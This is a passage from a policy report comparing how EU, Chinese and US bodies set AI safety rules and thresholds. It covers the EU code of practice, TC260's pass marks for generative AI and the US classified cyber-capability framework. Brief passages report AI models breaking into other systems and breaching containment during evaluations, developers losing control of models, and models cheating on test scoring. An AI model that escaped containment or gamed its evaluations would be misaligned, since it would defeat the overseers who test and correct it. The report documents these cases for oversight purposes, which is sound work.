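The European Commission and the AI Board, a committee of member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission could also have used the Act to give the code general validity across the Union, but it still describes the code as voluntary in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code therefore has more legal force than advice but less than it would have if fully adopted. A firm may refuse to sign, but it must then show by other means that it meets the same legal duties, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

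Signing the code mainly makes enforcement more predictable. The European Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories adhere to the code, so they don't have to devise and defend their own compliance method. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine. However, the code's safety chapter states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

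### Drafting by independent chairs

Drafting began on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, whom the European Commission divided into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards and governance, and their work became the safety and security chapter.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text, and participants commented on it. Developers had no vote, unlike the five firms on the panel in the earlier example, whose votes determined the threshold. But the code was voluntary and would have achieved little if the leading developers had declined to sign it, which gave developers leverage that no other participants had.

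The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They had to satisfy the "hundreds of participants" mentioned in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Andrews reported for the privacy professionals' association IAPP that the final text was due in May. It came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties took effect.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made the whole code less specific by dropping key performance indicators, which are measures for judging whether a commitment has worked. The Act suggests that codes include them where appropriate, but the chairs warned participants not to expect them in the final version and strengthened the reporting commitments instead. A regulator can learn a good deal from a long report, but it has to decide for itself whether the results are good enough.

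The final code contains 40 measures across three chapters, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). Two provisions of the safety chapter show the kind of detail the drafters could agree on.

### Who must test the model

The November draft called for independent experts to assess risks and safeguards over a model's lifetime, but left open much of how and when they would do it. By March, external assessment had become a separate commitment. Developers would obtain an independent assessment before putting a model on the market, unless they could show that the model was sufficiently safe. Afterwards, they would help outsiders explore its risks.

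The provision moved to an appendix in the final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) but still binds signatories. It requires a developer to have qualified outsiders evaluate the model in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the hazard, experience testing models and adequate information security. A developer may skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model whose risks are already acceptable, or if the developer searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. An open call lasting 20 business days is the chapter's example of a sufficient search.

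This is a mixed result for anyone who wanted a strict rule. The conditions became clearer, and an official can check whether a developer ran a public call. But the outside work now covers only evaluations of the model, rather than the risk as a whole. An evaluator might measure how often a model breaks into a simulated network without judging whether the developer's plan for handling that ability is sound. The developer also chooses the evaluator, and no score prevents release.

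Still, the chairs kept the provision, though with the exceptions, despite opposition from industry. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, objected during the drafting that lawmakers had already rejected compulsory third-party assessment when they negotiated the Act.

### How much risk is acceptable

The provision on acceptable risk developed differently. In the November draft, developers would define "tiers of severity", including one at which the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. The March draft turned this into a decision procedure in which a developer would compare its risk analysis with criteria it had set in advance, then decide whether to go ahead with developing or selling the model.

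The final chapter describes those criteria in more detail. For each main hazard, a signatory must define risk tiers, similar to what this report calls capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, although the signatory may add other measures. At least one must be a tier the current model has not reached. The signatory must explain why its criteria keep risk acceptable and leave a safety margin for error. It may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable.

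The chapter does not set the level of any tier. Suppose two firms, X and Y, both use AISI's simulated network attack. Firm X requires stronger safeguards if a model completes the attack at least once in ten attempts, while firm Y requires them only after eight completions. X's rule would apply to both GPT-5.5 (two completions) and Claude Mythos Preview (six), and Y's would apply to neither, although both rules are measurable and concern capability. The AI Office could tell Y that its justification was poor, but it could not cite a number in the code that Y had failed to meet.

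The numbers in the chapter are mainly deadlines. A signatory must send a first report within two days if its model may have caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten for a death. Deadlines are easier to agree on because a developer can promise to report quickly without accepting a limit on what it may release.

On tiers, the code largely turned existing practice into a commitment that a regulator can examine. Most of the company policies METR surveyed already had capability thresholds. The code adds a duty to justify those thresholds to the AI Office, which receives each signatory's safety framework and a report on each covered model.

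The code also contains a weak mechanism for raising standards. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. If one developer finds a better way to elicit hacking ability, the AI Office can ask others why they still use the old one. Clauses like OpenAI's have the opposite effect, because they let a developer justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a careless rival. But "state of the art" is more useful for choosing methods than for setting limits on risk.

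### The complaint about privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, argued in April 2025 that model developers had privileged access to the drafting of the code, and that this helped large technology companies weaken it. They drew on interviews with participants and on lobbying documents. Developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, while civil-society groups mostly took part in large online meetings, where they could submit questions and vote on which ones should be answered.

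Nobody disputes that the workshops took place. The European Commission publicly announced the first one in autumn 2024. The chairs were to lead the discussion, with questions based partly on the developers' own submissions. Participants could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The Commission defended this arrangement on procedural grounds, saying that the AI Office would give high-level minutes to everyone in the wider process and that all participants would receive the first draft at the same time. The chairs stressed their independence in the statement that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces with the final chapter.

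Meeting developers separately made sense because only they could explain what a proposed test would involve inside their companies. But the minutes did little to correct the imbalance. A campaigner who reads that "participants raised concerns about feasibility" can't tell which company objected or check whether its claim was true.

It is harder to tell whether the access changed the text. The best evidence for the complaint is what happened to large-scale discrimination. The first draft listed it among the systemic risks that developers should address, and civil-society groups wanted it to stay there. The March draft moved it to a list of additional risks that developers could consider. The final chapter names only four risks that developers must address for every covered model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human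 control. Developers must still look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The change suited the companies, but there was also a legal argument for it, since the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities and much simpler systems can discriminate.

External evaluation stayed in the code, which counts against the strongest version of the complaint. Developers clearly had better access than their critics, but they did not get everything they wanted.

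### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety chapter applies to fewer companies, since the Commission describes it as relevant only to the few with the most advanced models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, are not on the list.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that part but called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta's statutory duties are the same as everyone else's, so what it avoided was the code's particular way of meeting them. It also gave up a seat in the body where signatories and officials discuss what the code means.

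### The bodies that remain

The drafting groups were temporary, so they were not a standing panel. Three lasting bodies are now connected to the code, and only one is limited to officials and the firms that signed it.

| Body | Members | Protection against bias | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory Taskforce | Signatories that choose to join, with the AI Office in the chair | Public list of members and summaries of meetings | Discusses how to apply the code and comments on guidance |
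| Scientific panel | 60 experts serving as individuals | No employment by or contract with an AI provider, and public declarations of interest | Alerts the AI Office to risks and advises on tests and classification |
| Advisory forum | 174 selected members and five permanent institutional members | Balance between commercial and non-commercial interests | Gives opinions on request and comments on plans for standards |

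#### The Signatory Taskforce

Most signatories have joined the Taskforce, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI* (Werner, 2026). The AI Office must convene it at least once a year and may hear from outside groups. Taskforce members openly represent their companies, so the safeguard is public disclosure, subject to commercial confidentiality.

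The Taskforce cannot amend the code, but how the code is interpreted can matter nearly as much when the text contains so few numbers. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Taskforce discussed the clauses that let a developer change its safety approach when competitors release potentially unsafe models. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office wanted developers to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This puts useful pressure on companies over a serious weakness in their policies, but it is only advice, and a firm and an official could easily disagree about what is exceptional.

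#### The scientific panel

The Commission took the opposite approach to membership with the scientific panel, which it appointed on 1 June 2026. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) barred anyone employed by or under contract with a provider of an AI system or general-purpose model, and the bar lasts throughout the two-year term. Candidates also had to declare their paid and unpaid posts, research funding and advisory roles over the previous five years, current investments above a set amount, and relevant circumstances of close relatives. The Commission may dismiss a member who stops meeting the independence rules.

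These rules are stricter than the American ones on representative members, but they still let former employees of developers join. Miles Brundage, who led the auditing paper discussed earlier, worked at OpenAI until 2024 and is among the 60 members that the European Commission lists. Former staff may be unusually good at spotting what a company has left out of a report, and public declarations let others judge whether old loyalties matter. Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the safety chapter, are also members. They know why the chapter is worded as it is, but they may be slower than newcomers to conclude that it was badly designed.

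The panel's strongest formal power is the "qualified alert", a warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a systemic risk across the Union. An alert can lead the Commission to investigate a model, or to designate it as posing systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold. The panel can also help develop evaluation methods, including benchmarks, which could lead to a common European test, but it cannot set a score that models must reach.

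So far its work has been mostly preparatory. It held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November, members were still deciding the scope of their initial work on evaluations and on each of the main hazards.

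Excluding companies from the panel also means it lacks the data they would bring. In the EU, the panel can identify the information it needs, and the AI Office can legally require companies to provide it. This avoids giving companies a vote on the rules, but it works only if someone knows what information to request.

#### The advisory forum

Companies do have seats on the advisory forum, which covers the whole Act. The European Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, civil society and academia. The permanent members are the EU's fundamental-rights and cybersecurity agencies and three European standards organisations. The law requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial group, between small and larger firms (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). The Commission must consult the forum when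 it requests technical standards or drafts common specifications, and the forum must publish an annual report.

The AI Act Advisory Forum is so large that it is better suited to telling the Commission who objects to a rule than to technical work such as calculating a confidence interval. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, it adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, one from a digital-rights organisation and one from a Portuguese AI company. Members then discussed AI agents and AI companions as possible subjects for advice, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The forum had not yet settled its programme of work.

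### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. In *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and said an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

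The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. A developer that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

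This is early evidence that the code carries some weight. The Act requires evaluation but doesn't say that outsiders must do it, while the code specifies when they must. When the Office asked about external evaluation, it was using its statutory powers to examine a practice that the code's drafters had spelled out. But it has not publicly named the firms it asked, so nobody outside the Office can tell whether it treats signatories differently from firms that refused to sign.

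The AI Office sent later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the code and disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during evaluations. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the company had since changed in its risk assessment and security. Signing the code had not prevented the incidents, but it may have made the follow-up easier, because the Office could compare each company's explanation with the framework the company had promised to follow.

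The code will be harder to enforce when a company declares a risk acceptable and the AI Office disagrees. The Office would have to show that the company's risk tier or its reasoning was inadequate, under a code that lets the company propose both. That requires staff who can contest an evaluation in detail, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

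Outsiders have limited ways to start such a dispute. The Commission's public complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel, and people who work with the developer can report it anonymously. Neither channel is open to a member of the public who thinks a developer has set its risk tier too high.

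## China's standards committee and its numerical test for generative AI

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which is made up of officials, companies and academics, is a standing panel in the sense used here. It has agreed on a pass mark for generative AI models, under which at least 90 per cent of the answers sampled from a model must be free of 31 listed kinds of harmful content. The European code instead lets each developer set its own risk tiers.

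### Who sits on the committee

TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, but the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), leads it. TC260's chairman, Wang Jingtao, is a deputy director of the CAC, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards work. A senior CAC official is therefore in charge of drafting the standards that the CAC later uses as a regulator.

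The committee grew from 48 members to 81 when its second term began in January 2016. USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation* reports that the seven vice-chairmen came from the CAC, the ministries for industry and public security, and the agencies for security testing, encryption, certification and state secrets. The secretariat was at the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI). Four foreign companies, previously observers, became full members for the first time. Telecompaper's *China cybersecurity body welcomes foreigh tech companies* (2016) names them as Microsoft, Cisco, Intel and IBM.

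The committee does its detailed work in working groups. In March 2026 it set up one for AI security, WG9, led by Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) counts 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens.

### From draft to national standard

A working group considers a proposal for a new project. Drafting organisations then write a text, which the committee publishes for comment and revises. Two government agencies, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration, issue the final version. A number beginning with "GB" marks a mandatory national standard, and "GB/T" marks a recommended one.

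For generative AI, TC260 first took a quicker route, releasing a technical document in its own name. It published a draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), in October 2023 and finished the text less than five months later. The final version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), is numbered TC260-003.

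The national standard took longer. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), the draft from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, appeared in May 2024. The two agencies issued the final text, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in April 2025, and it took effect that November as GB/T 45654-2025.

### What the numbers require

Both final texts use the same numbers, but the numbers have a different status in each. In TC260-003, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation that does not affect the overall result. GB/T 45654 puts many of its numbers in an appendix of assessment methods "for reference".

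| What the company checks | Number | Status in TC260-003 | Status in GB/T 45654 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful or "unhealthy" content in each data source | At most 5% | Required | Required |
| At least 4,000 training items, checked by hand | At least 96% acceptable | Required | For reference |
| At least 10% of the training data, checked by software | At least 98% acceptable | Required | For reference |
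| Size of the main bank of test questions | At least 2,000 | Recommended | For reference |
| Answers to at least 1,000 of those questions | At least 90% acceptable | Required | 90% required, sample size for reference |
| At least 300 questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused | Required | For reference |
| At least 300 questions it should not refuse | At most 5% refused | Required | For reference |

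The 31 kinds of harmful content fall into five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical advice.

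### One chatbot's results

Suppose a company is preparing a text chatbot and, before collecting training data, samples 1,000 pages from each of two websites. It finds unlawful or unhealthy content on 38 pages from the first and 62 from the second. The first site's rate of 3.8 per cent is within the limit, but the second's rate of 6.2 per cent exceeds it, so the company may not collect data from the second site.

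The company checks the first site's data again after collection and filters it. Staff then read 4,000 randomly chosen items and reject 130, so 96.75 per cent are acceptable. Software accepts 98.4 per cent of a larger sample. Lantern's training data passes both checks.

Next, the company writes 2,000 test questions and draws 1,000 at random. Human reviewers accept 930 of Lantern's answers and software accepts 912, both above the required 900.

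Lantern initially fails the refusal test. It refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, above the required 285, but it also refuses 18 of 300 legitimate questions, and the maximum is 15. After the company makes the model less cautious, it refuses only 12 legitimate questions but also only 281 of those it should refuse. After more training, it refuses 14 legitimate questions and 287 of those it should refuse, and it passes.

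Having both limits is good design, because a chatbot that refused everything would produce almost no harmful content and, without the second limit, could easily pass. The questions a chatbot should answer must include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot deal with political risk by making its chatbot refuse all questions about politics.

### How a recommended standard acquires force

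Ignoring a recommended standard is not in itself illegal, but companies are under pressure to comply because of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Under Article 17, a company that offers the public a service that can shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator.

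The Interim Measures give little detail on how to do the assessment. SESEC describes TC260-003 as the standard for it, and Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* treats the committee's draft as a supporting document that makes the Measures more specific. Under TC260-003, companies are to submit their assessment reports when they file. GB/T 45654 also states that it supports filing, testing and evaluation.

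A company that wants to launch a public chatbot therefore has a strong reason to meet the standard, since it would otherwise have to persuade the regulator some other way. The standard is only a recommendation, but in practice it is close to a requirement for launch.

The filing process still leaves room for judgement. Under TC260-003, a company may assess itself or hire an outside assessor. If it misses a requirement, it can try to prove that another measure is equally safe, or explain what it has done and how it plans to comply. Its overall result is then recorded as "partially" meeting the requirements. The document does not require the regulator to reject such a filing, so a score of 89 per cent need not stop a launch. When a company assesses itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts must sign the report, which makes it harder for them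 to deny later that they knew the result.

The scope also differs from the European one because the Chinese test applies to services offered to the public, however much computing went into the model. A small public chatbot may need to pass the test even though a far more capable model that a developer uses only internally does not.

### What the drafting record shows about influence

GB/T 45654 lists 41 drafting organisations. Of these, 23 are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group, DeepSeek and MiniMax. The rest are universities and state bodies, including CESI, the national computer emergency team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The earlier TC260-003 lists 35 organisations, 17 of them companies. Zhipu AI, SenseTime and Baichuan AI are listed only in TC260-003, and DeepSeek only in GB/T 45654. Neither list includes a foreign company,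 although foreign firms have had seats on the committee since 2016.

The main pass marks did not change between the first draft in October 2023 and the final standard in April 2025. If companies bargained over the 90 per cent, they probably did so before the public saw any text. Several other duties did change:

- The October 2023 draft said that answers "shall not contain erroneous content". TC260-003 and the national standard ask companies only to use technical measures to reduce errors.
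- The same draft required limits on how many conversations minors could have in a day and how long they could last. The final national standard requires only that guardians be able to set limits, for example on usage time.
- TC260-003 told companies to act against a user who entered unlawful or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The national standard lets each company choose the number.
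- TC260-003 required a company building on someone else's foundation model to choose one already filed with the regulator. The national standard has no such clause.
- The May 2024 draft required an assessment of the supply of chips and software. The final text omits it.

Most of these changes made things easier for companies, but that is weak evidence of capture. No developer could have promised a chatbot that never makes a mistake, so both an honest engineer and a lobbyist would have asked for the first change. The drafters also dropped two clauses that could have helped particular companies. The clause on filed models would have favoured developers that had already filed. The clause encouraging buyers to look for a secure supply might have benefited Shanghai Enflame, an AI chip designer that is on both lists of drafters.

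One change went against the companies. The May 2024 draft had moved the 90 per cent pass mark into the reference appendix, but the final version put it back among the requirements.

Readers can trace these changes in the published texts but cannot tell who was responsible for them. GB/T 45654 lists more than 80 individual drafters without giving their employers, and neither final text records who proposed or opposed each clause. The May 2024 draft left the space for drafting organisations blank, so commenters could not tell from the document which organisations had written it. Neither final text requires companies to publish their scores. Without the scores, outsiders cannot check whether the firms that helped write the test pass it more easily than their competitors.

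### A precise number and a valid test

The 90 per cent rule has one large advantage over the cyber-attack tests discussed earlier, which is that it uses far more attempts. If answers are independent, a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 88 per cent will pass a 1,000-question test only about 3 per cent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 92 per cent will fail about 1 per cent of the time. Luck therefore matters little unless a model is very close to the pass mark.

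But these error rates apply only to the questions in the bank, which the company writes. The company also writes the rules for judging answers and can do the judging itself. Two companies could test the same model using banks that both meet the standard's quotas, and one could pass with 97 per cent by asking direct questions while the other failed with 80 per cent by asking questions that disguise their purpose.

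GB/T 45654 suggests that developers use risky test questions to improve a model and then test it again, and it does not require them to keep a separate set for the final assessment. The question bank is therefore not a held-out test, though monthly updates help a little. The standard allows the regulator or an independent assessor to use secret questions but does not require it.

Because the test has a single pass mark, a model can also pass while failing completely on one hazard. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the company can distribute the other 870 as it likes. If the bank has 50 questions about terrorism, about 25 will appear in a sample of 1,000. A model could answer all 25 unacceptably and still score 97.5 per cent if its other answers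 were acceptable. The refusal test might catch this failure, but it also combines all its hazards into one score.

A separate minimum for each hazard would fix this. The present test gives each bad answer the same weight, so setting separate minimums would also force the drafters to decide whether promoting terrorism is worse than disclosing a trade secret.

### What the test leaves out

The test measures what a model writes, mainly to control content, and does not cover whether the model can break into a network, act for hours without supervision or help someone make a weapon. A company could include questions about weapons under terrorism or national security, but it does not have to. Even if it did, the required refusal rate would be far too low for such a hazard. Someone who tried 20 versions of a forbidden question, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of success, would get at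 least one answer about 64 per cent of the time.

TC260-003 tells companies to be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks such as malware and biological or chemical weapons. This passage was not in the October 2023 draft. TC260 added it in February 2024 without a test or threshold, and the national standard omits it.

TC260 discusses severe risks at more length in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The framework covers the misuse of AI for weapons and the loss of human control over AI, but it is guidance and sets no score that a model must reach.

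By spring 2026 the committee was also working on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. According to SESEC, WG9 considered a proposed specification for agent security, a draft of general security requirements for agent applications and a draft on code-generation services at the committee's meetings that began on 31 March. The secretariat released a technical report on agents. The committee was also still drafting a method for grading the security of AI applications, according to SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026).

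These projects could extend the committee's work from what models write to what they do, but agreeing on a pass mark would be harder. Chinese regulations already listed 11 types of illegal and 9 types of unhealthy information before TC260 began drafting, so the drafters had an official list of what counted as harmful content. To write a comparable test for autonomous attacks, they would first need to decide how much risk is acceptable.

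## United States federal bodies from 2024 to December 2026

No federal panel in the United States published a pass mark for AI models comparable to TC260's between 2024 and December 2026. Three bodies that included companies could only give advice or do research. In June 2026 the government itself took responsibility for setting a cyber capability threshold, which it classified. Since September the leading developers have been agreeing on safety standards among themselves, while officials follow their progress.

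### Three bodies that set no threshold

The Department of Homeland Security set up its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024, under an executive order President Biden had signed in October 2023. The 22 founding members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, along with academics, civil-rights advocates and elected officials. They advised the department on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

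The board produced one framework, in November 2024. The framework divided voluntary responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. It asked developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and to support independent assessments of models that posed heightened risks to infrastructure. It set no numerical thresholds for capability or risk, so a developer could follow it with almost any test and decide for itself what result was acceptable.

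The board lasted about nine months. In January 2025 the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order. This shows how easily a panel that rests on an executive order can be ended, but it is weak evidence about whether such a board could agree on a threshold, because nobody had asked it for one.

In February 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that develops measurement methods, announced a much larger group, a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations to support its new AI Safety Institute. Members signed research agreements with NIST and helped with methods for testing models and managing their risks. The consortium provided technical help but did not set scores that models had to reach. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation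 (CAISI) in June 2025.

NIST got access to unreleased models through separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements let NIST examine major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

The National AI Advisory Committee has lasted longer than the Homeland Security board, partly because Congress created it by statute. Its early members included staff of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. In July 2026 NIST invited nominations for the committee and its subcommittee on law enforcement, to fill vacancies as they arise. According to PYMNTS's *AI Oversight Enters a Crucial Summer of Deadlines*, the committee advises the President and other officials but does not write or enforce regulations.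 Its mandate includes American competitiveness, safety, legal rights and responsibility for violations that involve AI. With such a broad mandate, it could recommend that someone set a threshold for hacking ability, but it would be poorly suited to deciding how many attempts the test should allow.

The White House, rather than a panel, set the best-known federal AI threshold of these years. Biden's order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold determined only which models the requirement covered, and it ended when the order was revoked.

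### A classified threshold for cyber capability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave three agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. A model above the cyber-capability threshold is a "covered frontier model".

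| Decision | Who makes it | The developers' part |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure cyber capability | The three agencies, after consulting other officials | None specified, though agencies may share assessments with them |
| When a model counts as covered | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | None specified |
| Terms on which the government sees a model | The three agencies | They help design the framework |
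| Whether to submit a model | The developer | They are free to refuse |
| Which "trusted partners" get early access | The government and the developer | They help choose |
| Whether to release the model | The developer | The order creates no licence or permit |

The NSA's threshold is a scope threshold, meaning that it determines which models the framework covers. Unusually, it is based on what a model can do rather than how much computing went into training it. The drawback is that a developer may not learn that its model is covered until the government has tested it.

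Crossing the threshold triggers no safeguards, and the order sets no pass mark. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. A developer that planned to give a model to selected power companies on 1 March could therefore give the government access as early as 30 January. It could also wait until 28 February, because the order sets no minimum period, although the framework may set one.

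The Congressional Research Service identified three ways the scheme could miss dangerous models. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. Developers that join may also face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and test results, which gives companies a reason not to join.

Companies also had a reason to join. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The order gives the government no power to stop a release after a worrying test, but a company that remembered this episode might submit its model early to avoid a surprise later. This makes the framework less voluntary than its text suggests, and makes it harder to know whether a participating company agrees with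 the threshold or wants to stay on good terms with the government.

The order also created an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", a joint body through which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators were to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to fix first. The clearinghouse shares information but does not write requirements for models.

#### What the government withheld

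The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. It did not release the document, disclose the testing metrics or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

The order classified the benchmarking process from the start, so there was no reason to expect the metrics to be published. But it contained no provision making the framework secret. Without revealing any test questions, the government could have published how long it normally keeps a model, who sees the results and whether a developer can contest a designation. Companies helped to design those terms, and without the text outsiders can't tell what they asked for or received. The European and Chinese texts don't show who proposed each clause either, but anyone can read what the drafters agreed on.

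The best argument for secrecy is that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Hickok (2026), a critic, acknowledges this benefit in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. Secrecy also protects held-out test questions, and keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for developers to adjust their testing to land just below it.

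These are good reasons to hide the questions, and fairly good reasons to hide the exact threshold, but they do not justify hiding everything. The UK's AISI has published how often named models completed its simulated network attack, and no one has shown that this made the test useless. The NSA could publish less, such as how many models it had assessed and how many it had designated, and still protect its methods.

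Hickok worries more about oversight. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Small companies and researchers cannot learn what the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Even a developer that learns its own result cannot compare it with how a rival was treated. Hickok also cites news reports, published days after the order, that the administration had asked CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. If the reports are right, the public lost a civilian source of test results just as the classified one began.

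#### One agency in two roles

The order is somewhat unclear about whether the NSA director determines the threshold, the status of each model, or both. Iris Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), reads it as both and objects that nobody outside the NSA can catch the agency's errors.

Such errors are quite likely in this field. If the NSA's scoring missed the kind of cheating that AISI found, a model that cheated could look like a capable hacker. Only the agency that designed the test could discover the mistake, and a bad threshold would be just as hard to spot.

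Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from technical research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, though the centres already have secure facilities and qualified staff.

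This would probably help with technical errors. It would do less about institutional loyalty, because the Defense Department would be paying the assessors to check one of its own agencies. An assessor that answered to Congress would be more independent but might take longer to set up.

Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model could give one company an advantage over its competitors. The order lets the government and the developer choose the partners. If a developer's largest customer gets a model a month before the customer's rivals, outsiders cannot check whether the reason was security or business.

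Developers have no vote on the NSA's threshold, so they cannot set it to suit themselves, but the public has to trust that the agency got it right.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The agreement is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding".

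The signatories accepted four layers of control over frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
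- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The Accord does not name a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also has no capability threshold and no pass mark.

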